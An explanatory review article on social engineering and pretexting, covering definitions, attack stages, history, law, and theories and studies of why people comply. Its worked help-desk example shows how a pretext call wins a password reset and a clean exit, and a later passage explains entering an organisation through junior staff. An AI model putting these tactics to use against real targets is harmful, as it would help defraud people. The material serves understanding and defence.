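# Social engineering and pretexting: how attackers win trust, why people comply, and what AI changes

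## What social engineering and pretexting are

Social engineering means deceiving a person into giving information, money or access that they would otherwise refuse. For example, an attacker who can't guess a password may phone someone who can reset it and lie about who is calling. The lie is usually a pretext, an invented role and situation that make the request look legitimate. Pretexting means using a pretext to obtain something. The person the attacker tries to deceive is the target, and a target who falls for the deception and is harmed is a victim.

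Official definitions of social engineering differ on what the attacker is after. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists several. Some mention only obtaining information, such as a password. The definition from NIST's digital identity guidelines adds unauthorised access and fraud, and says the attacker works by "associating with the individual to gain confidence and trust". This wider definition is more useful because it covers cases such as an accounts clerk who pays a forged invoice without revealing a secret or letting anyone into a network.

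Researchers have had trouble deciding what counts as social engineering. *Social Engineering in Cybersecurity* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) defines it as an attack that exploits human vulnerability through social interaction to breach the security of cyberspace, which excludes con artists who don't use computer networks. Other definitions are too broad. *The Concept Evolution Analysis of Social Engineering* (Wang, Zhu and Sun, 2021) examines one that requires only persuasion through social interaction with a computer involved, and gives the example of a small boy who messages his parents to ask for five dollars for lunch. His request counts as social engineering under that definition because the definition doesn't require deception.

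Social engineering also requires a human target. Khan, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion of Presence*, reviewed 31 studies that discuss how to classify social engineering attacks, and judged that 35 per cent of the attacks in this literature were not social engineering. One of their examples is SQL injection, in which the attacker feeds database commands to a website and deceives no one. Writers disagree about whether searching a company's rubbish for staff lists counts. The attacker doesn't talk to anyone, so it fits better as preparation for social engineering than as an instance of it.

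### The main forms

Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to click, reply, pay or log in. One definition in NIST's *phishing* entry describes it as "a digital form of social engineering". In spear phishing, the attacker uses facts about one person or a small group to tailor the message to them. Voice phishing, or vishing, is done by telephone.

"Pretexting" refers to the story an attacker tells, whereas "phishing" and "voice phishing" mostly refer to the channel the attacker used. The same story can be used over any channel. An email about an undelivered parcel has a pretext (the courier, the parcel), and so does nearly every fraudulent phone call. TechTarget's *social engineering* page, a trade-press glossary, is therefore a little misleading when it lists pretexting alongside these as one more technique.

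Social engineering can also happen in person. Khan and colleagues describe two kinds of role that attackers play. Some pose as people with rank, such as a manager or an auditor, and count on junior staff to obey. Others pose as a courier, a technician or a contractor, whose presence in a building needs little explaining. In either role, the attacker shows their face and cannot revise the plan halfway through. Failure usually has immediate consequences, while a failed phishing email has almost none for the sender.

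Business email compromise is fraud by false payment instructions. A message that seems to come from an executive tells staff to approve a payment, and the money goes to the attacker. Longtchi, Montañez Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Internet-Based Social Engineering Psychology, Attacks, and Defenses*, found that it causes the largest financial losses of the 26 attack types they catalogued. They cite FBI tallies of $26 billion in a report covering the period up to July 2019 and $43 billion in a later one.

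### The stages of an attack

Writers agree more on the stages of an attack than on its definition. For in-person attacks, Khan and colleagues list choosing a target, researching it, building a credible story, carrying out the plan, gathering information, reaching the resource and leaving safely. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe a cycle in which the attacker's gains feed back into the original goal. Most accounts follow the same basic sequence of researching the target, making first contact, building trust, making the request and leaving.

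In an invented case, a man wants to get into the email of someone in a furniture company's accounts department. He decides to phone the company's IT help desk on the pretext that he is that employee and is locked out of his account.

An attacker's pretext determines what he has to find out beforehand. To pass as a colleague on the phone, for example, he needs a real employee's name and department, and preferably the name staff use for the login system.

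When an attacker calls a help desk, the woman who answers wants to know who he is and why he is calling. If he pretends to be a locked-out colleague, he answers both questions. The story also explains details that should make her suspicious. He is calling from a number she does not recognise and has not written from his company address, supposedly because he can't get into his account.

She trusts him partly because he mentions the right system and the right manager, which she takes as a sign that he works there, although an outsider could have learned both. She also trusts him partly because her job is to help people with this kind of problem. He may add a deadline or a senior colleague's name, drawing on what the psychologist Robert Cialdini called principles of persuasion, common reasons why people say yes. The pretext makes these details seem natural.

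Then he asks her to reset the password. The request would be outrageous from a stranger, but it is the only sensible one for a locked-out colleague to make, and she might wonder if he didn't make it. In a good pretext, the invented person needs what the attacker wants.

The last step is the exit. He thanks her and hangs up, and she logs a routine call. Khan and colleagues note that attackers usually plan two strategies, one for getting in and one for leaving without suspicion. Here one story does both, because she thinks the problem is solved and has nothing to report. The weak point is that everything she knows about the caller came from him. If she had called back on the number in the staff directory, she would have reached the real employee.

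This is a standard example. A dictionary of hacker slang lists a phone call from "a fellow employee with an urgent access problem" among the "classic scams" in its entry on *social engineering*. Real attackers often repeat the stages, using what they learn from one call as research for the next.

### From reformers to phone phreaks

Social reformers used the phrase "social engineering" long before hackers did. Gehl and Lawson's *Masters of Crowds* describes a generation of American experts around 1900 who believed they could engineer society much as others engineered bridges. In 1911, Edwin Earp, a professor of Christian sociology, published *The Social Engineer*, which proposed removing the causes of poverty and vice as well as caring for the victims. Scientific managers applied the idea in factories. Edward Bernays, one of the founders of public relations, described his trade as "a broad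 social-engineering process".

Wang, Zhu and Sun trace the security sense of "social engineering" to about 1974, among phone phreaks, hobbyists who explored and exploited the telephone network. Phreaks called the operators in switching centres, posed as company staff and talked them into giving information or help. The evidence for the date is veterans' memories. Bill Acker recalled the term from around 1974 and said that phreaks had previously talked of "pretexting", a word the FBI had coined for a method of its own investigators. John Draper recalled introducing "social engineering" himself in the mid-1970s, unaware that social scientists already used it. Gehl and Lawson's *Social Engineering* (2022) begins its history of the person-to-person kind in 1976. The earliest printed use that Wang, Zhu and Sun found is in a September 1984 article in the hacker magazine *2600* about searching telephone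 companies' rubbish. Phishing followed in 1996, when attackers posed as the support service of America Online, an internet provider, to collect its customers' passwords.

The term is at least eighteen years older than Kevin Mitnick's 2002 book *The Art of Deception*, to which many writers credit it, but Mitnick did a great deal to make it famous. He spent almost five years in jail for stealing computer code from companies including Motorola and Nokia, and on 2 March 2000, weeks after his release, he testified before a US Senate committee. *The testimony of an ex-hacker* describes how he got confidential taxpayer information out of government agencies. He first called employees of the Internal Revenue Service and the Social Security Administration to learn the name of the computer system, the commands that staff typed and the agency's jargon. Once he could talk like an insider, he called other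 employees with the pretext that he was "a fellow employee having computer problems", and they issued the commands for him. On another occasion he phoned Motorola while walking home from work, and within 15 to 20 minutes he had persuaded someone to send the source code for one of its phones to a server.

Mitnick told these stories about his own successes while offering the committee his expertise, and he didn't say how many of his calls failed. He told the senators that people were "the weakest link in the security chain", a line that security trainers have repeated ever since. But when Senator Joseph Lieberman asked whether most hacking worked by manipulating people, Mitnick said that most of his own had, but that most of the hacking "out there" exploited flaws in software.

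### Pretexting and the law

American law addressed pretexting one kind of record at a time. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 made it illegal to obtain customers' information from financial institutions under false pretences. No federal statute at the time specifically prohibited this for telephone records, and online brokers openly sold them.

In 2006 it emerged that Hewlett-Packard had hired private investigators to find out which of its directors was leaking to journalists. The investigators had phoned telephone companies, posed as board members and reporters, using Social Security numbers to support the pretense, and obtained their call records. *It's an easy hop, skip, and jump from phone phreaking*, a trade-press article published by Dark Reading as the affair unfolded, reported that the investigation of directors went back more than a year. The article also cited a *New York Times*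 report that the company had studied getting agents hired as cleaners or secretaries in two San Francisco newsrooms.

Patricia Dunn, who chaired the board, apologised and lost her position. California, whose own law did forbid this kind of pretexting, brought four felony charges against her, which a court later dismissed. Congress passed the Telephone Records and Privacy Protection Act in December 2006, and President George W. Bush signed it in January 2007. Obtaining phone records by pretexting now carries up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000, or $500,000 for a company. A bill had been before the Senate since February 2006, and the scandal sped up the law's passage.

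In Britain, pretexting is informally called "blagging". Section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018, like a section of the 1998 Act before it, makes it a crime, punishable by a fine, to knowingly or recklessly obtain personal data without the consent of the organisation that controls it. A blagger who tries to get money can be prosecuted under the Fraud Act 2006 and imprisoned for up to ten years.

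### How researchers measure success

Mitnick's book also proposed that organisations launch simulated attacks on their own employees, an idea that Garfinkel singled out as controversial in *World's greatest computer hacker raises alarm*. Many organisations now do this, mostly by email, and these exercises supply much of the data on phishing. They usually measure the click rate, the share of recipients who follow the link. For phone calls and face-to-face requests, researchers use the compliance rate, the share of targets who do what the attacker or experimenter asks. The denominator matters, because a compliance rate among people who picked up the phone will be higher than one among all the numbers dialled.

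You can't identify the cause of a rate from the rate alone. An experiment to find the cause needs a control group that gets either no treatment or the ordinary one. People should preferably be assigned to groups at random, so that only chance decides who is in which group. For example, 100 of 1,000 employees might click on a plain test message, while 200 of another 1,000 click on a personalised one.

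Researchers often report such a difference as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of people who did it divided by the number who did not, and the ratio divides one group's odds by the other's:

(200 / 800) ÷ (100 / 900) = 2.25

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The personalised message drew exactly twice as many clicks, though the odds ratio of 2.25 is easy to misread as "2.25 times as likely". The gap between the odds ratio and the ratio of click rates widens as clicking becomes more common. With click rates of 80 and 40 per cent, the odds ratio is 6, but people are still only twice as likely to click.

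A confidence interval shows how precise a study's estimate is. A 95 per cent interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95 out of 100 repetitions of the study. In the example, the interval runs from about 1.7 to 2.9. With a tenth of the employees and the same click rates, it would run from just under 1 to about 5.1, and the study could no longer rule out that personalising the message made no difference.

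Precision does not help if a study measures the wrong outcome, and stated intentions, clicks and completed frauds are different outcomes. A stated intention is what people say on a questionnaire that they would do. They answer at leisure, often knowing the subject is fraud, with no caller waiting. The woman on the furniture company's help desk might well write that she would never reset a stranger's password.

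A click is real behaviour, but it may gain the attacker very little. Some people open a link out of curiosity and close the page when prompted for a password, and security software that opens links to inspect them can be recorded as a click. One message can therefore get more clicks than another but fewer passwords. Some attacks don't need a click, since a clerk can act on a false payment instruction without opening a link.

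For a fraud to be completed, the later steps must also work, such as logging in with the stolen password or getting the transfer through the bank. Researchers can seldom measure completed frauds because they cannot take people's money to see whether they would hand it over. Police and company records include completed frauds but rarely the targets who hung up, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them.

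## Theories of why people comply

The woman on the furniture company's help desk reset a password for a stranger who seemed to be a colleague in trouble. Some theories of compliance list the cues that make people say yes. Others describe how people decide, and what makes them stop and check.

### Cialdini's principles

Cialdini studied persuasion from the inside, observing which techniques salespeople, fund raisers and marketers taught and used most. Rhoads and Cialdini explain in *The Business of Influence* that the techniques that survive are probably effective, because sellers drop the ones that fail or go out of business, and teach trainees the ones that succeed. Cialdini sorted these techniques into six principles and later added a seventh.

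Reciprocity is the rule that people should return favours, which lets someone help first without fear of losing out. The obligation doesn't depend on liking the person who did the favour. In a 1971 experiment by Dennis Regan, an assistant gave some participants a bottle of cola and later asked everyone to buy raffle tickets from him. Among participants who got no cola, those who liked him bought more tickets than those who disliked him, but among those who got one, liking him made no difference. The favour has to come first. When researchers enclosed a $5 cheque with a survey, 52 per cent of people completed it. When they promised $50 on completion instead, 23 per cent did, compared with 21 per cent of people offered nothing.

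Scarcity persuades people in two ways. Rare things are often better than common ones, so people use rarity as a quick sign of value. People also resist losing a freedom they already have, which the psychologist Jack Brehm called reactance. After Miami banned phosphate detergents, people there rated them more highly than people did in Tampa, where they were still on sale, and even thought they poured more easily. Phishers often warn targets that they are about to lose access to an account.

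People obey authority because they grow up following parents and teachers, who know more and control rewards and punishments. Obeying an expert is usually a good shortcut for adults too, so people come to respond to signs of rank without checking whether they are genuine. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments are the best-known evidence.

Commitment works because people want to be consistent, so they find it awkward to refuse a request after agreeing to a similar one. Social proof matters most to people who are unsure what to do and take other people's behaviour as evidence of what is right. Liking makes people readier to agree with those who seem pleasant, familiar or similar, which is one reason attackers try to build rapport with their targets. Cialdini later added unity, a sense of shared identity, as between relatives or members of the same profession. In a passage reproduced in Neuroscience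 Marketing's *What is Unity, Cialdini’s 7th Principle?*, he wrote that he had missed it because it was "hiding beneath the surface of my data all along".

The influence of each principle varies between countries. Michael Morris and colleagues asked one bank's staff in four countries about responding to a co-worker's request for help. Americans felt obliged to help if they owed the co-worker a favour, Chinese staff if the co-worker had ties to someone senior in their own unit, Spaniards if the co-worker had ties to their friends, and Germans if the rules called for it. A fraudster posing as a colleague would therefore need a different story in each country.

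### Principles drawn from fraud

Cialdini's evidence came mostly from lawful selling. Paul Wilson, an expert on cheating, worked on *The Real Hustle*, a BBC series whose presenters played hundreds of scams on unsuspecting people in front of hidden cameras and then gave the money back. Stajano and Wilson (2011), in *Understanding Scam Victims*, drew seven principles from them:

- Distraction: people absorbed in what interests them don't notice what else is happening.
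- Social compliance: people have learned not to question authority.
- Herd: people relax when others appear to be taking the same risk.
- Dishonesty: the target's own wrongdoing draws them in and then keeps them quiet.
- Kindness: people want to help.
- Need and greed: anyone who knows what a person wants can use it to steer them.
- Time: people in a hurry decide with less reasoning.

In one scam that exploits kindness, a woman beside a jacked-up car asks a couple to change her tyre, borrows their keys so that she can warm up in their car, and drives it away. In another, a barman learns that a customer will pay $200 for the return of a lost ring, tells the man who found it that the reward is $20, and ends up buying the worthless ring from him for $50. The barman would be embarrassed to complain because he tried to cheat someone himself. The same embarrassment helps explain why police records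 miss so much fraud. Stajano and Wilson acknowledge that their material came from a television show, not a controlled experiment. A show has little reason to broadcast people who didn't fall for the scams.

David Gragg listed seven psychological triggers in a 2003 paper for security staff, written for the training organisation SANS. They are strong affect (a surge of emotion), overloading (more information than the target can weigh), reciprocation, deceptive relationships, diffusion of responsibility and moral duty, authority, and integrity and consistency.

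*Principles of Persuasion in Social Engineering and Their Use in Phishing* (Ferreira, Coventry and Lenzini, 2015) merged the three lists. A later version, in *Persuasion* (Ferreira and Teles, 2019), has five principles. The table shows roughly which of the five each older item fits under.

| Merged list | Cialdini | Gragg | Stajano and Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Authority | Authority | Social compliance |
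| Social proof | Social proof | Diffusion of responsibility and moral duty | Herd |
| Liking, similarity and deception | Liking | Deceptive relationships | |
| Distraction | Scarcity | Strong affect, overloading | Distraction, need and greed, time |
| Commitment, integrity and reciprocation | Commitment, reciprocity | Integrity and consistency, reciprocation | |
| No clear place | Unity | | Kindness, dishonesty |

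Every list includes authority, but only Stajano and Wilson's includes kindness. They consider it loosely related to reciprocity, except that the hustler doesn't have to do anything for the target first. Its absence from the merged list is a serious gap, because help-desk staff and receptionists are paid to be helpful, and the caller in the furniture company's case had done nothing for the woman he deceived.

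### Quick judgement, slow checking and habit

Two-process theories of judgement try to explain why the same person spots one fake invoice and pays another, which the lists of persuasion principles don't. In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's 1986 version, people sometimes weigh the arguments in a message (the central route) and sometimes rely on surface cues such as who sent it (the peripheral route). On this view, persuasion principles work as peripheral cues and should matter most when people have little time, energy or reason to think.

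Montañez, Golob and Xu (2020), in *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks*, connect this with research on attention. Acute stress makes people more likely to decide automatically, and it narrows what they notice. A person alarmed by an email may read its text closely but miss the odd sender address. Heavy workloads and long stretches of monitoring also impair performance. Montañez and colleagues caution that the monitoring results may not apply to a busy office, because the experiments usually gave people a dull task and little else to do.

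People skip checking out of habit, as well as from fear and hurry. Someone who opens forty attachments a day opens the forty-first calmly, without making any judgement. Arun Vishwanath, Brynne Harrison and Yu Jie Ng included this habit in their *Suspicion, Cognition, and Automaticity Model of Phishing Susceptibility* (2018), which starts from the observation that the effects of anti-phishing training wear off as people return to their usual ways of using email.

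In their model, the more suspicion a message arouses, the safer the recipient is. Suspicion depends partly on how the recipient thinks about the message. People who believe that the internet is risky process messages more carefully, which raises suspicion, while relying on quick cues lowers it. Habit also matters, and it is strongest in people who have trouble controlling their use of email. A habitual reader may click before thinking at all. If this is right, teaching people the signs of a fake will help only when they are paying attention.

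The team tested the model in two experiments that exposed participants to different kinds of phishing email. But suspicion is hard to measure, because asking people whether they are suspicious tends to make them so, and people who answer afterwards already know what they did.

### Why people seldom doubt

Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, published in 2014, holds that people ordinarily believe what others tell them without considering that it might be false. They start to doubt only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive for lying, a shifty manner, an inconsistent story, a conflict with known facts or a warning from someone else. If the prompt is weak, they may go back to believing.

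This default is sensible because most people are honest most of the time. When Kim Serota, Levine and Franklin Boster asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours, 60 per cent said none, and 5 per cent of the sample told almost half of the lies. A good pretext removes the prompts for suspicion by giving the supposed locked-out employee an innocent motive, a coherent story and the right manager's name.

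People are poor at spotting lies even when asked to look for them. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents, covering 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths without training or aids. On average, they judged 54 per cent of statements correctly, where guessing would get 50. They recognised 61 per cent of the truths but only 47 per cent of the lies.

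Such judges would do badly outside the laboratory. If 10 of 1,000 messages were lies, judges with these rates would catch about 5 of them and wrongly doubt 386 of the 990 honest ones. Someone who believed every message would miss all 10 lies but would judge 99 per cent of the messages correctly.

The 54 per cent figure applies to people who could only watch, listen or read, so it is a poor guide to how well someone would do if they could phone a supplier to check an invoice. Levine argues that people usually discover lies later, from evidence, not from the liar's manner. Chris Street disputes the idea that people believe by default. He argues that people who lack good evidence make an informed guess from the context, which usually favours honesty but can favour deceit, for example when they are listening to a salesperson. Both accounts predict that help desk staff will usually believe a routine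 caller. They differ about people who expect fraud, whom Street would expect to lean towards disbelief from the start.

### The coexisting-choice-criteria model

Being right 99 per cent of the time is a poor record if the remaining one per cent is ruinous. Embrey and Kaivanto (2022), in *Many phish in the C*, use decision theory to take account of costs. A reader can open an email or quarantine it, and it can be genuine or malicious, which gives four payoffs:

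- BTN, the benefit of opening a genuine email
- CFP, the cost of quarantining a genuine email
- CFN, the cost of opening a malicious email
- BTP, the benefit of quarantining a malicious email

The letters stand for true and false negatives and positives, where a "positive" is an email that the reader treats as malicious. Let p be the chance that the email is malicious. On average, opening it is worth (1 − p)BTN − pCFN, and quarantining it is worth pBTP − (1 − p)CFP. A reader who calmly compares these will open the email when

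(1 − p)(BTN + CFP) > p(CFN + BTP)

Suppose a clerk at the furniture company receives an invoice by email. If it is genuine, dealing with it promptly is worth £6, and setting it aside costs £4 because the supplier has to chase. If it is malicious, opening it costs £4,980 on average, and quarantining it is worth £20 because the IT department can warn others. Opening the email instead of quarantining it therefore gains £10 if it is genuine and loses £5,000 if it is malicious. If one such email in 1,000 is malicious, the expected gain from opening it is £9.99 and the expected loss is £5, so she should open it. If an odd detail raises the chance to one in 100, the expected gain is £9.90 and the expected loss is £50, so she should quarantine it. She should quarantine any email with more than about a one in 500 chance of being malicious, or about one in 5,000 if the possible loss were ten times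 as large.

Embrey and Kaivanto argue that if everyone decided like this, phishing's success would depend on the four payoffs, which attackers can hardly change. This overstates the case, because an attacker can also lower the reader's estimate of p with a convincing forgery. Even so, careful calculation can't explain why so many phishing emails use alarm and deadlines, which ought to make a calculating reader warier, or why people click on messages they would recognise as fake if they looked twice.

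For this reason, each person in the model has four ways of deciding, called choice criteria. In deliberation, the reader makes the comparison above. In behavioural choice, the reader still weighs the options, but with biases psychologists have documented, such as giving losses extra weight. In impulsive choice, a strong emotion such as greed or fear stops the reader from weighing the options. In routine choice, the reader processes the email as one more item of work and never considers whether it is safe. Embrey and Kaivanto set the chance of clicking on a phishing email at negligible for deliberation and low for behavioural choice. They set it at 1 for impulsive and routine choice, which they call a simplification.

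Each email triggers one of the four criteria at random, with probabilities that depend on the person, the situation and the cues in the message. In the simplest version, each criterion gets a score:

score = the person's baseline for that criterion + (susceptibility to each cue × emphasis on that cue, added up over all cues)

The probability of a criterion is its score divided by the total of the four scores. An email that stresses one cue has less room for others, so an attacker does best by aiming each email at a single criterion.

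Suppose the clerk's baselines are 0.80 for deliberation, 0.10 for behavioural choice and 0.05 each for impulse and routine. She clicks on a phishing email 1 per cent of the time when she deliberates, 10 per cent under behavioural choice, and always under impulse or routine. If the email's cues don't affect her, she clicks about 12 per cent of the time. An attacker then sends one that looks like a regular supplier's monthly invoice, and this cue adds 0.60 to her routine score, raising it to 0.65 and the total from 1 to 1.6. The chance that she handles the email by routine rises from 5 to 41 per cent, and her chance of clicking rises to 45 per cent. Even training that made her infallible whenever she deliberated would lower her chance of clicking by only half a percentage point.

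The model also explains why attackers on organisations often compromise someone unimportant first and then move towards the people they want. An outsider can easily send an exciting offer but can't easily imitate the organisation's routine emails. Suppose the furniture company has 200 staff, 5 of whom can approve payments, and each of the 200 has a 2 per cent chance of impulsively clicking on such an offer. If they act independently, there is about a 10 per cent chance that at least one of the 5 clicks and a 98 per cent chance that at least one of the other 195 does. The attacker will probably get in through one of the 195 and can then learn what a routine message to the 5 looks like.

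Embrey and Kaivanto tested a consequence of the model on 332 students at Lancaster University. They randomly assigned each student to the university's usual anti-phishing course, a course that taught students to interrupt routine handling of email, or one that taught them to interrupt impulsive reactions. Everyone then judged six emails, four of them fake. Students who took the usual course got 53 per cent right, close to Bond and DePaulo's average. Those who took the routine course scored nearly 10 percentage points higher, and the impulse course made no reliable difference.

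The gain came mostly from the genuine emails. The routine course raised the share that students recognised from 49 to 65 per cent, while its effect on spotting fakes was smaller and could have been chance. An anonymous reviewer pointed out that students were probably deliberating throughout the phishing test, so the course may only have changed how they judged emails they were already examining. Embrey and Kaivanto agreed that only mock phishing sent to people's ordinary inboxes could settle the matter, as their own model implies. *Many Phish in the C* (2018), their earlier preprint, had warned that people who know they are taking a test reveal little about how they act on impulse or by routine.

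### Do the theories predict anything?

A predictive theory should let researchers say in advance which of two messages will get more people to comply. The lists of principles mostly haven't done this. Khadka (2024), in *Persuasion and Phishing*, applied the merged list to 200 phishing emails from an online archive and found distraction in 171, authority in 116 and social proof in 7. Ferreira and Teles had found authority the most prominent, along with strong affect, integrity and reciprocation, but they had coded only subject lines. Earlier studies got different results from both.

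Some of the disagreement comes from loose labels. Khadka counted a polite greeting to a "valued customer" as a deceptive relationship, and a bank's name alone as authority. Real banks write the same way, so without a comparison group of genuine emails, nobody can tell whether these features distinguish phishing from ordinary business. Counting how often attackers use a principle also doesn't show how well it works.

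Studies of effectiveness also conflict. *A Survey on the Principles of Persuasion as a Social Engineering Strategy* (2024) cites one study in which social proof worked best and others in which it was among the least effective principles, behind authority, consistency and reciprocity. Longtchi, Montañez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *Internet-based Social Engineering Attacks, Defenses and Psychology*, found too few quantitative results to combine in a meta-analysis. Their 2022 survey listed 41 psychological factors that attackers can exploit. By 2024 Longtchi and colleagues listed 46 and judged that email attacks had exploited 44 of them, so the list fits almost every attack and can't explain why some succeed and others fail.

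Defenders of the principles have two replies. Stajano and Wilson say that their particular principles "are not that important". They want designers to accept that ordinary people behave in a few exploitable ways and to build systems that stay safe when they do, and a rough list is enough for that. Rhoads and Cialdini make a stronger claim and point to experiments. In a 1995 study by Michael Cody and colleagues, each of the six principles significantly increased clothing purchases when department store clerks used it. The principles did predict behavior there, although the customers had come to shop and the clerks had real goods to sell. The argument that effective techniques survive applies less well to phishing, because a fraudulent email costs so little to send that a technique can be profitable while failing on nearly everyone.

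Truth-default theory has passed a stricter test. If people recognise 61 per cent of truths and 47 per cent of lies regardless of how many of the statements they judge are true, their overall accuracy should rise linearly with the share of truths. Levine and colleagues varied that share in experiments published in 2006, and accuracy rose much as they had predicted.

The coexisting-choice-criteria model also makes predictions, but its flexibility makes them hard to test. With four criteria and Cialdini's seven principles as cues, each person has 28 susceptibilities and 4 baselines, and a company sends too few test emails in a year to estimate 32 numbers per employee. With so many free numbers, the model could fit almost any click rate after the fact. Its broader predictions are easier to check. For example, it predicts that people will click on far more phishing emails in their own inboxes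 than they misjudge in a test they know they are taking.

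## How attackers build rapport: recorded calls, chat logs and insider accounts

People say yes more readily to someone they like, but lists of persuasion principles don't explain how a stranger gets people to like him. Psychologists call this building rapport, where rapport is a felt connection between two people, marked by attention, warmth and ease.

### What rapport is

*The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates* (Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal, 1990) divides rapport into three components. Mutual attentiveness means each person takes an interest in what the other says and does. Positivity means friendliness and care. Coordination means the two take turns smoothly and seldom misread each other. People can have one component without the others. Old friends in a heated argument are well coordinated but not very positive, and people crossing a busy street coordinate their movements while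 paying each other little attention.

Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal hypothesise that the balance between the components of rapport changes as people get to know each other. In their account, warmth and attention matter most at a first meeting, because each person is judging the other and looking for signs of welcome. Both expect some awkwardness and overlook it. Later they expect to understand each other easily, and coordination matters more than warmth. The data in their article, a meta-analysis of studies of nonverbal behaviour, cover only positivity.

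If they are right, deception is easiest at the start. Someone can show warmth and interest without feeling either, and the other person may then feel rapport. Coordination is harder to fake because people have less conscious control over it and it depends on seeing things from the other person's point of view.

Closeness also grows through self-disclosure. Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor argued in 1973 that people begin by exchanging superficial facts about themselves and move on to more intimate ones. In a 1997 experiment, Arthur Aron and colleagues gave pairs of strangers 45 minutes of questions that became steadily more personal. These pairs felt closer afterwards than pairs who made small talk. Pairing strangers who didn't disagree on important matters made no reliable difference, which suggests that similarity matters less than what people tell each other. A deceiver can make up personal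 details, since a new acquaintance can seldom check them.

### Competition calls

Researchers can rarely listen to criminals' calls, so much of the evidence comes from substitutes. *The DEF CON 24 Social Engineering Capture the Flag Report* (Social-Engineer, 2016), written by the organisers, describes one of these, a competition at a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Fourteen contestants, chosen from more than 150 applicants, each had 25 minutes in a soundproof booth to phone employees of one information security company. Many had never made such a call before. They completed 160 calls and won points for learning facts such as which browser the staff used or which firm cleaned the offices. Getting an employee to visit a particular web address earned the most points.

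Three judges scored the calls live. Nevada law forbids recording a call without both parties' consent, so there were no recordings to analyse afterwards, and the organisers' account of what worked is based on the judges' impressions.

The judges thought the best contestants knew the company's internal vocabulary, built good rapport and asked harmless questions before sensitive ones. One contestant pretended to help an employee work out why a fake link was failing, and the employee gave him many of the answers he wanted while they worked on it. Contestants who didn't make clear at once who they were and why they were calling tended to ramble and never built rapport. In a short call, the pretext seems to come before rapport, since an employee can hardly relax with a caller she can't place.

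Some newcomers worked their nervousness into the pretext, and several who sounded young did well posing as interns or students. This fits Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal's idea that people forgive awkwardness in a stranger. Awkwardness may even make a supposed intern more believable.

Employees most often gave away how long they had worked for the company, followed by whether it had a cafeteria. These are ordinary small-talk topics, though contestants may also have asked about them more often. The rules banned threats and serious intimidation, so the competition favoured friendly callers and can't show whether friendliness works better than fear.

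### Published accounts of real calls

In *How social engineers use persuasion principles during vishing attacks*, Jones, Armstrong and colleagues looked at calls outside competitions. They searched academic databases, Google and YouTube and found 68 articles and videos that described 86 real attacks in detail. Callers wanted money in about half of the attacks and information in most of the others. About three-quarters of the attacks targeted individuals, and the rest targeted organisations.

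Two researchers answered 34 yes-or-no questions about each attack, such as whether the caller claimed to belong to a reputable institution. Each question fell under one of the five principles in Ferreira and colleagues' merged list, and a principle counted as present if any of its questions got a yes. By this measure, authority appeared in 95 per cent of the attacks, social proof in 91 per cent and distraction in 90 per cent. Liking, similarity and deception, which the list treats as one principle, appeared in 76 per cent. Commitment, reciprocation and consistency, also treated as one, appeared in 26 per cent.

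The counting rule makes a principle easy to find because a single yes is enough, and it favours principles with more questions. Each principle had between five and nine. If every question had an independent 20 per cent chance of a yes, a principle with nine questions would appear in 87 per cent of attacks and one with five in 67 per cent, even though callers were equally likely to use each element.

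The figure for social proof is also misleading. It came largely from callers who stressed the benefits of doing what they asked. Jones and colleagues classed this as social proof, although it has little to do with what other people are doing. Ferreira and colleagues had found social proof rare in phishing emails, and Jones and colleagues took the contrast as a sign that attackers behave differently on the phone, but a difference in how the two studies labelled tactics could explain much of it.

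Callers seldom claimed authority over the target, as a boss might. They usually claimed to come from a reputable institution, and often said they were entitled to the information they wanted. They seldom pretended to be in a hurry, but more often said the matter was urgent. Few did the target a favour or flirted, which Jones and colleagues suggest would seem odd in an unexpected call. In the most common type of attack, which combined every principle except commitment, callers always used some form of liking, but no single form appeared in most calls. How callers choose to seem pleasant may depend on the target.

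This sample probably overrepresents successful and dramatic calls, because a call that ends after ten seconds seldom becomes an article or a video. Jones and colleagues did search for unsuccessful attempts too. Like Khadka's counts of phishing emails, the figures measure how often attackers used each principle, not how well it worked.

### Calls to people who were only pretending

Scam baiters pretend to fall for a fraudulent call to waste the caller's time, and many post the recordings on YouTube. In *An analysis of scam baiting calls*, Wood, Kepkowski and colleagues (2023) collected 825 videos and discarded about 60 per cent of them, mostly because they contained no real conversation with a scammer or only short snippets. They kept calls in which the baiter seriously played the victim, and cut each transcript where the baiter revealed the trick. This left 341 calls totalling 90 hours. In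 138 of them, the caller posed as an official and said that criminals had misused the target's Social Security number. Another 110 were about refunds, 63 offered fake technical support and 25 promised a reward.

Wood and colleagues used a topic model, software that groups utterances by the words they tend to share, to sort what the scammers said into 50 topics. They then fitted a hidden Markov model to each type of scam. This model treats a call as a series of hidden stages, each with its own mixture of topics, and estimates both the mixtures and the chance of moving from one stage to another. As a check, three of the researchers labelled the stages by hand in one call of each type. Their labels matched the model's fairly well for three of the scams and poorly for the reward scam, which had the least data.

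All the scam types except the reward scam followed the same broad order. The caller greeted the target, explained a problem, gave instructions and then tried to get money. A second program could usually identify the type of scam from the caller's first utterance alone. Both results suggest the callers were working from scripts.

Friendly chat tended to occur close to the payment instructions. Wood and colleagues suggest that callers chat then because that is when they most need the target's trust. But scam baiters never intend to pay, so they may be the ones changing the subject when the caller mentions money. The recordings can't distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers suspect that both are partly true.

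Scammers may also adjust their speaking speed to the person they are talking to. On the YouTube channels whose baiters spoke faster, the scammers tended to speak faster too. On one channel the baiter averaged 3.0 words a second and the scammers 2.9, while on another the baiter averaged 2.2 and the scammers 2.0. This evidence is weak because there were only six main channels.

Scammers who posed as officials mixed warmth with bullying. Their language was angriest when they explained the supposed case and ordered targets not to interrupt. In the small talk, they apologised for other officers' behaviour, and one sympathised with a scambaiter who had mentioned a dead husband. The software that scored emotions analysed only the words, not the tone of voice. Unlike Jones and colleagues, Wood and colleagues found that social proof played no significant role, probably because they didn't count promised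 benefits as social proof.

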